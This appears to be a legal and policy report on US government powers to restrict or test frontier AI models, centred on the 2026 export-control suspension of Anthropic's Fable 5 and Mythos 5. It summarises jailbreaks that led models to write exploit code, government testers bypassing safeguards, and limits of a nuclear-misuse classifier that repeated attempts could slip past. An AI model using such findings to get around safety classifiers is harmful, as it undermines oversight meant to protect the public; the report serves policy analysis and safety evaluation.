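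Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter's main terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This suggests that Commerce cared more about who was using the model than about what it could do.

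On June 30 Commerce withdrew the license requirement, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The withdrawal covered both models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), although Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access to Mythos 5. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. According to the law firm Steptoe, it also agreed to coordinate future launches with officials.

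Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Export law does not require developers to get approval before selling a model to Americans, and President Trump's June 2 executive order had disclaimed any such requirement. But Commerce used a license requirement to obtain the cooperation that the order had left voluntary.

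### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, who had previously led AI policy at the White House, gave the fullest public defense of the order. In his account, as described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that officials then turned to export controls as a last resort. He also said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable.

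Anthropic gave a very different account on the day of the shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying this standard for recalls to every frontier developer would essentially stop all new releases.

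Anthropic published more detail on June 30. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

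These results come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. They show that this report was poor evidence of a danger specific to Fable 5. They do not show that Fable 5 was safe, because a different jailbreak might have exposed much more.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

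Other explanations rest on weaker evidence. According to Forecast International, Politico reported that two senior officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. The agency's finding is not public, and confirming that a jailbreak works would not establish how much harm it could do. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

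Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. This dispute could have been a motive, but no public evidence shows that it caused the order.

### The powers that Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. BIS did use section 4817 in 2021 to list gene-assembly software, so the claim is probably true only of interim controls.

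The second provision was 15 CFR 744.22, part of the EAR. It lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could deploy the models, but he didn't explain what military-intelligence work the models would make possible.

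He did not cite section 744.2, the nuclear catch-all, or section 744.4, the chemical and biological one. Before the letter became public, some lawyers expected a weapons-related basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes is-informed letters as a tool for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce has often used them that way against Chinese chip companies. The June order therefore sets no precedent for treating a model as a CBRN risk, and it suggests that officials can restrict a model without alleging such a risk.

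### Is model access a release of technology?

The order is valid as an export control only if three statements are true:

- The models are technology or software that the EAR cover.
- A foreign person who uses a model thereby receives an export or "release" of it.
- Commerce can require a license for all such use, in every country, by private letter.

The government has a reasonable case that the EAR cover the models. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always applied to intangible technology and software, and describes a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The weights are a file stored in the United States, and Anthropic has never published them.

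But Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology must also be needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't say what that item was. Relying on the weights alone would avoid this difficulty but would not justify the order because, as Rozenshtein observes, such a control would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not ordinary users. It might also keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

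Most of the dispute is about whether using a model counts as a release. For a foreign national inside the United States, the government needs a deemed export, which requires a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* collects BIS's earlier statements on what a release is. BIS explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not "reveal" anything.

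A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The comparison with potential access is inexact because that phrase best describes someone who could open a file but hasn't, while Fable 5's users were using the model. But the question under the EAR is what that use reveals, and an answer about tax law or a corrected spreadsheet formula reveals almost nothing about how to build Fable 5.

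For a user abroad, the government can also argue that there was an ordinary export. But Anthropic sends a user in Toronto only the model's answer, not the model. In advisory opinions on earlier cloud software from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website in June 2026, BIS said that a provider who lets customers use software remotely is selling a service, not exporting, if it transfers no technology or source code.

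An agency can change its interpretation of its own rules, but companies had relied on those opinions for years, and Anthropic learned of the change from a private letter that threatened prosecution. Commerce also cannot easily rely on the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which cover some cloud services. Those sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which has its own exemption for informational materials.

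Opponents of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS control remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. They argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The bill is some evidence of how legislators understood the law, but courts usually give little weight to a bill that hasn't become law, since its sponsors may only want to remove doubt. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they give BIS's own reading of the law.

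#### The distillation argument

The government's most promising reply concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a Chinese laboratory can reproduce much of a model's ability this way, access to the model may be nearly as useful to it as stealing the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models.

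The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the possibility of distillation should not make model access a release, by analogy with the rules on object code. Sharing object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the source code.

This is a good argument for foreign nationals inside the United States but a weaker one for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For users abroad, the better answer is that distillation takes an enormous number of questions. The risk of distillation may justify action against an account that is plainly harvesting answers, and perhaps a license requirement for customers with links to a foreign AI laboratory, but it gives little reason to restrict someone in Canada who asks for help with a contract. Distillation also gives the laboratory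 a different model trained on Fable 5's answers, not Fable 5 itself.

#### Individual answers as the controlled technology

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, suggests a different basis for control, similar to Just Security's argument about model outputs. An individual answer might be controlled technology, for example if someone needs it to develop or use software for cyberattacks. This would remove the problem of release, because the company sends the answer to the user.

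This is the best available theory, but it does not match what Lutnick did. He required a license for the models by name, without identifying a category of answers or a controlled item that the answers would help someone develop. Most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Commerce could argue that it had to block everything because Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. That argument would depend on a factual question about how well the filters worked, on which the two sides disagreed. It would also mean controlling answers that don't exist yet, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's position on potential access.

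#### A worldwide order by private letter

Even if access counts as a release, the order was much broader than section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. Lutnick's order also covered civilians in countries such as Norway. Commerce could reply that there is a risk of diversion everywhere, because a Chinese or Russian agency can open an account through a Norwegian front company. But the same is true of almost any product sold online, and this reasoning would leave the list of countries with no effect. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

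Section 4817 has no such geographical limit, but there is no sign that the government had put Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through the interagency process and public comment that the section calls for.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) sets out their 12 questions. They asked Lutnick to identify every power he was relying on and to say whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817. They also asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it, and the criteria for lifting the order. Another question, central to Anthropic's defense, was whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether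 Commerce had tested them against the same standard.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing, S&P Global (2026) reported on July 17. He said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from license applications. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review those applications. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's reported role, Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

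Kessler is probably right about section 744.22, which does not require other departments to approve a letter. His answer is less convincing for section 4817, because the interagency process there determines which technologies Commerce may control. His reference to CAISI is also open to question if Anthropic accurately reported that CAISI's researchers admired even the old safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since the strongest available safeguard can still leave a risk that officials won't accept, but Commerce has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

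Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another leading developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government the partners' names.

On June 23, an Anthropic customer challenged the order in the federal district court in Washington. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked the court to vacate the order and block its enforcement, arguing that giving someone access to a model is not a release under ECRA or the EAR. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that the company also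 accused the government of exceeding its powers under IEEPA, although Lutnick had relied on ECRA.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers on the case, said it was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. The court never ruled on that question or on whether access is an export, so Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

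### The same order on biological grounds

Suppose that government testers find a way around a model's biology safeguards and conclude that its answers would substantially help an untrained person develop a biological weapon. Suppose also that Commerce sends the developer the same order as on June 12, covering every foreign person worldwide, but cites section 744.4, the chemical and biological catch-all, or section 744.6, the rule on support by US persons.

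| Defect in the June order | Under section 744.4 | Under section 744.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide order based on a rule about a few countries | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Loose fit between the harm feared and the end use cited | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| No process to identify the technology under section 4817 | Vanishes if Commerce does not cite 4817 | Vanishes if Commerce does not cite 4817 |
| No controlled technology named | Commerce could name methods for producing listed pathogens | Does not matter, because the rule covers conduct |
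| Access may not be an export | Remains, except for answers that contain controlled technology | Vanishes if selling access counts as support |
| Nearly all the users affected have no link to the harm | Remains | Remains |
| No published criteria or evidence | Remains | Remains |

Section 744.4 would be a clearly better legal basis than the one Commerce cited in June. It has no list of target countries, so officials would not have to explain why a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services applies to Norway. Rozenshtein's theory about model answers would also be much stronger, because the control list already includes technology for producing certain pathogens.

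But a letter under section 744.4 must still concern the export of an item, and the great majority of answers contain no controlled technology, so the arguments about release would all apply again to those answers. The section's wording on end users also fits poorly with an order covering everyone who isn't American. Commerce could more easily defend a letter that named suspicious accounts, or one that required a license for answers about producing listed pathogens. A developer would probably respond to such a license requirement by blocking those answers and leaving the rest of the model available.

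Section 744.6 is the strongest provision in the EAR for a government determined to stop a model. BIS does not have to show that selling model access is an export, because the section restricts conduct, including services such as selling access. It only has to tell the company that the service "could involve" support for a weapons use.

Its weakness is that "could involve" has no obvious limit, since almost any service to the general public might reach someone planning an attack. A court might well conclude that BIS must point to an actual weapons effort, or at least an identifiable group of customers. Evidence that the model gives real uplift would help the government by distinguishing the model from a search engine, but it would not identify any particular customer as dangerous.

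Using weapons law would also leave open how the government should measure the danger. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic relied on the first standard in June when it said that other models could do the same things. The "material contribution" test for licenses under section 744.4 also concerns what the model adds, but officials don't have to apply it before sending the letter, which requires only an "unacceptable risk". A developer could therefore lose its foreign market immediately and have to argue afterwards that an open-weight model gives the same answers.

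The government would have a better reason to act first in a biological case. Hoefer points out that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. A software company can at least repair the flaw a hacker used, while a pathogen may keep spreading. But dividing users by nationality would make even less sense than it did in June, because a foreign-persons order under section 744.4 would let an American keep using the model even with the same plan as a barred foreigner. The June shutdown stopped American users too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

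The same approach would not work for all CBRN weapons. The nuclear catch-all exempts friendly countries, so it could not support a worldwide order, and there might be no catch-all to support an order about radiological weapons.

A public rule would address the secrecy and the complaint that Commerce singled out one company. The Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know in advance whether its model was covered. BIS would still have to decide whether to control the model's weights, its answers or its use. To control use, BIS would need either to explain convincingly why its cloud opinions no longer apply or to have the new power in the Remote Access Security Act.

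## Emergency powers, reporting orders and government testing

Export controls affect an American developer mainly through its foreign customers and employees. To get developers to report on their models or let the government test them, officials have instead used the Defense Production Act (DPA), emergency powers over foreign transactions, and voluntary agreements. Congress did not write the DPA or the emergency powers specifically for CBRN weapons, but presidents have applied both to such weapons.

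### Section 705 and the reporting rule for AI models

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. It has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Preventing a CBRN attack easily fits that definition, so disputes about using the Act for AI are mostly about what the government can make a company do.

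Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act. This includes inspecting a company's records and property, and anyone who willfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises the power for the Commerce Department, mostly by surveying industries that supply the military. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, BIS last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

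President Biden used section 705 much more ambitiously in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these models partly by their capabilities. The first example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, and the others were powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

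Companies had to report how they trained such models, how they protected the training from theft or tampering, and who held the model weights. They also had to report how the models performed in red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

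The order used computing thresholds to decide who had to report, until Commerce could write a better technical definition. BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 with slightly different thresholds.

| What triggered a report | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training any model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | No separate threshold |
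| Holding a large computing cluster | Capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second | Capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with network links above 300 gigabits per second |

The biological threshold was one-thousandth of the general one, to cover small specialized models. ESM3, a protein design model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. That was ten times the order's biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one, so the proposed rule would not have covered it. The proposal was better suited to general-purpose chatbots than to the specialized tools that most concern some biologists.

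Under the proposed rule, a company would have notified BIS each quarter if it had crossed a threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training, security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

Neither the order nor the proposed rule let BIS stop a release. A company could have reported that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon and then released the model without breaking the reporting rule. But the report would have gone to BIS, which also sends is-informed letters and could have used the information to justify an export restriction. The report would also have made it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know about the danger.

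Critics said that the DPA is about producing goods, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. *Existing Authorities* considers both objections legally dubious, since section 705 is a power to collect information and its text does not require an emergency. A better objection is that Biden's order required reports indefinitely, while earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one time. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that even peacetime surveys of companies would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of the people who owned and worked in them. Nobody took these objections to court before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. BIS never finalized the proposed rule.

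A future president could issue a similar order for as long as section 705 remains in force. It would be harder to use the section to make a company hand over a model for testing. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that compelled disclosure of a model doesn't fit neatly into any part of the DPA, and that the part containing section 705 exists mainly to help officials administer the rest. The government could reply that model weights are company property and that section 705 lets it inspect property. But an inspection must help officials carry out the Act or assess industry's capacity to support national defense. Asking for existing test results is much more like an industry survey than running new tests on a company's unreleased product.

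### Priorities, allocations and voluntary agreements

Title I of the DPA contains the Act's best-known powers. Under the *priorities* power, the government can place an order that a company must fill before its other work. Under the *allocations* power, the President can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense.

The government routinely uses priorities in military purchasing, including for software. It has used allocations much less. The Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on the allocation power in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country during the COVID-19 pandemic, a use that *Existing Authorities* omits when it dates the last allocations to the Cold War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, counts the pandemic as a use of allocations but describes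 the broader powers in Title I as largely untested.

In theory, allocations could support a licensing system. The government could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met its standards on CBRN risk, or order the others to put different work first. *Existing Authorities* describes this as an unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I. Before controlling the general distribution of a material, the President must also find that it is "scarce and critical" and that the country can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the statutory text quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might meet this condition in a shortage, but a model's weights would be hard to call scarce because anyone who holds them can easily copy them.

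Under Title I, the government could place a priority order for access to a model already on sale and use that access to test the model for weapons-related capabilities. An order to retrain the model to stop answering dangerous questions would be harder to defend. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for an item or service it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise, and a retrained model looks like a new product. Rozenshtein notes that some agencies believe they can compel companies to make things they don't ordinarily make, but the statute doesn't clearly provide for this.

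In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. He didn't carry out the threat.

Section 708 lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies. Competitors that agree to limit what they sell or delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, but government approval gives them a defense against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. Developers could use such an agreement to share warnings about dangerous biological capabilities, adopt common safety tests, or jointly slow the growth of their training runs. *Existing Authorities* suggests that this kind of cooperation could become an effective voluntary substitute for licensing. An agreement would bind only the companies that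 joined, so a developer that stayed out could sell what the others had agreed to hold back.

### Whether the DPA is in force

The DPA is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. The Act has always needed periodic renewal. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A later extension ran to September 30, 2026. President Trump signed the latest stopgap law on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). An August draft of part of that law sets the new expiration date of December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump invoked the Act on October 22 to support oil production (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for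 oil production, refining*).

If Congress does not extend the DPA by the December date, the government will lose section 705 and Title I but keep section 708, because the expiry clause does not apply to voluntary agreements. The government could still approve a safety agreement between AI companies, but it could not use the DPA to demand their test results.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring parts to September 2031 and limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit might restrain a president less than it appears to, because the United States has had a declared emergency over weapons of mass destruction since 1994. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion bill by mid-August.

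### The weapons-proliferation emergency

President Clinton declared that emergency on November 14, 1994, in Executive Order 12938. He found that the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and of the means to deliver them, was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the United States. Those words come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires the threat to come wholly or in substantial part from abroad. Presidents have renewed the emergency every year. The order doesn't mention radiological weapons, so it has the same gap as the catch-all controls.

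Once a president has declared an emergency, IEEPA lets the president block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and require reports on those transactions. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and the government can impose civil penalties without proving that the violator knew it was breaking the rules.

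Under Executive Order 12938 of 1994, as President Clinton amended it in 1998, the State Department can penalize a foreign person who has materially contributed to the weapons efforts of a country or group of concern, or tried to. The penalties include bans on selling to the US government and on importing goods into the United States. President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13382 of 2005 is stronger. It lets the government freeze the US assets of weapons proliferators and of people who give them "financial, material, technological or other support". Americans may not provide funds, goods or services to anyone designated under that order. BIS still cites Executive Order 12938 as one of the legal bases for its catch-all controls.

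These powers would work well against a known foreign customer. Suppose a company abroad uses an American model to help a government develop chemical weapons. If the Treasury Department put the company on its sanctions list, the model's developer would have to close the company's account. Because the ban covers services, nobody would need to decide whether model access is an export, the question that caused so much trouble in June 2026. The developer also would not have to know anything about the company's research, since it could check the list.

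The sanctions do not reach users the government has not identified, let officials test a model, or stop a developer from releasing a model to Americans. A president could try to use the 1994 emergency to forbid a developer from offering a named model to any foreign person. If the developer could not check its users' nationality, the result would be another shutdown like the one in June. But Congress put a limit in IEEPA that has no exact counterpart in the export rules.

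### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. Congress wanted to stop sanctions from blocking the exchange of ideas between Americans and foreigners.

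The exemption helped to defeat President Trump's 2020 attempt to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions. They found that videos, photographs and other posts on the app were probably informational materials, and that a ban would at least indirectly restrict their movement. The judges rejected the government's argument that the ban fell outside the exemption because it regulated business transactions.

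A developer would argue that a chatbot's answers are information in the ordinary sense, and that banning foreign access to the model restricts their export just as the TikTok ban restricted videos. The government could reply that, in several sanctions programs, Treasury Department rules limit the exemption to materials that are "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. A chatbot writes its answer after the user asks, whereas TikTok's users had already made their videos. A court might not apply this limit to an automated answer, because the words do not appear in the statute and Treasury wrote them mainly to stop Americans from producing new work for people under sanctions.

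Open model weights have a better claim to the exemption than closed ones, because a published file exists before anyone downloads it and because published weights are generally outside the EAR. Treasury's Iran rules, for example, deny the exemption to transactions involving software subject to the EAR, which could include closed weights if they count as software. Open release would therefore fall outside both the export rules and the emergency powers that a president might use in their place.

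The exemption has an exception for CBRN purposes. It does not protect exports controlled under certain older export provisions "to the extent that such controls promote the nonproliferation" policies of the United States. Congress replaced most of those provisions in 2018, and a developer could argue that the exception therefore no longer applies. A court would probably try to preserve the exception's purpose. If it did, the exemption would not protect an answer containing a controlled method for producing a pathogen, but it would still protect ordinary answers from the same model.

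### What the 2026 tariff ruling implies

In February 2026, the Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs on goods from most countries, relying on his power to "regulate" their "importation". The Court held, by six votes to three, that those words do not include a power to tax imports. Three justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance. The other three relied only on an ordinary reading of the text.

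The ruling does not affect ordinary sanctions, because IEEPA expressly lets the President block and prohibit foreign transactions. It does make it harder for a president to derive powers that the Act doesn't mention, such as requiring American developers to get approval before they release a model at home. Ball and Frazier wrote in May that courts would probably reject any attempt to use IEEPA to subject American companies to government review. They were right to doubt it, since a release from an American company to American users may involve no foreign property.

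A foreign-access ban with exceptions for licensed customers would be less vulnerable to the tariff ruling, because it would look much like an existing sanctions program. The informational-materials exemption would be a bigger obstacle than that ruling. The Biden administration tried a more modest approach in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed using IEEPA to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. That proposal relied on a separate emergency declared over cyberattacks, and Commerce never finalized it.

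### Government testing for weapons risks

The government does most of its testing without these compulsory powers. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

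In November 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the institute's first. They tested the model's biological knowledge and skills, its hacking and programming abilities, and its safeguards. Using publicly known methods, the American testers got around the built-in safeguards they tested in most cases. Anthropic had released the model before the report was published, and the agreement gave the institute no power to prevent the release.

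CAISI still depends on developers' cooperation. Ball and Frazier reported in May 2026 that the leading companies were already giving it their models voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not require the government to publish its findings and did not include every frontier developer. Outsiders therefore often can't tell which weapons-related tests a model has gone through or how it performed.

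Testing AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge requires the Energy Department, because much of the information needed to check a model's answers is Restricted Data. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile, has the cleared experts and secure computers for this work. In April 2024, NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The detailed results are not public.

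Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier to sort nuclear conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation was about weapons and not, for example, nuclear medicine or energy policy. Anthropic used the list to write more than 300 artificial test prompts and to develop the classifier. This let the company use government expertise without giving the NNSA its users' conversations or putting classified weapons data into a commercial product.

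Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent. Anthropic was already running it on part of its traffic, where it caught attempts by the company's testers, who did not know about it. It also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system correctly cleared by reviewing several conversations together.

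These results are good for a small test, but they do not show how well the classifier would perform on millions of real conversations. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, no false alarms would be consistent with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, or 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations in every million harmless ones. The classifier also missed about one harmful prompt in 20, and someone determined to get an answer can ask many times. It detects the subject and apparent purpose of a conversation, not whether the model's answer is correct, so the developer cannot use it to determine whether an answer contains Restricted Data.

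Voluntary testing can still have legal consequences. A warning from the NNSA would give a developer notice that matters under the Atomic Energy Act, and a warning from CAISI about biological answers could prompt BIS to send an is-informed letter. A developer that cooperates therefore gives the government evidence it may later use against the model, although one that refuses may appear to be hiding something.

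### Executive Order 14409 and its secret framework

President Trump added a separate review process on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs officials to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and public release may come later.

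The trigger is unrelated to CBRN weapons, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but had no unusual hacking ability would not qualify. The section on frontier models also gives no specific role to the Energy Department or HHS. The leading general-purpose models will probably qualify anyway because of their cyber abilities, and the order doesn't forbid officials from testing them for weapons risks during the same period if the developer agrees. Specialized biological models are the models likely to be left out, as they were in the 2024 reporting proposal.

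The order's denial of any licensing power only stops officials from citing the section on frontier models as the source of such a power. Another part of the order preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models under export law ten days later without breaching the order, though doing so plainly departed from the order's voluntary approach.

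The order required officials to design the voluntary framework by August 1. They finalized it in August but did not publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, reported on August 5 that the White House intended to keep it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote on October 13 that it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

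### Is voluntary review a license in practice?

Several writers think that the government now in effect licenses frontier models, because of what happens to companies that do not cooperate. Commerce cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models on June 12. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials used export law to block the model for everyone, knowing that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. Mondaq's *License To Model*, an article by lawyers for businesses that use AI, describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The head of BIS said much the same to Congress in July.

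Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reported on June 29 that OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, was waiting for government approval, which suggested that Anthropic was not a special case. De Mooy describes a two-week period in which only organizations selected by unpublished criteria could use the model. She suspects that AI companies cooperate because they expect to be worse off if they resist. Rozenshtein similarly argued that the Pentagon's threat to use the DPA did not have to succeed in court if it was credible enough to change what companies did.

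The administration replies that the order requires nothing. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule, and the Congressional Research Service lists this as a weakness of the order, since companies that decline leave gaps in the government's knowledge. Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Ball and Frazier point out that no company wants to have skipped federal testing just before a wave of attacks that used its model. The main developers were giving models to CAISI before the order existed and before anyone had used export controls on a released model, so the June threat can't explain all of their cooperation.

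The critics more accurately describe the position of a large closed-model company with customers abroad. Such a company can lose its foreign market overnight through a private letter, with no published standard to meet beforehand. An ordinary license at least specifies what its holder may do and for how long. Cooperating with the government may not protect the company much either. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, even though the government had helped to test it.

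The word "license" is less accurate for other developers. The threat is much weaker against a company that has already published its weights. An order about foreign persons would have little effect on a start-up that has no foreign staff and sells a biological model only to American laboratories. The start-up also falls outside the cyber trigger, so it cannot volunteer for review under the order.

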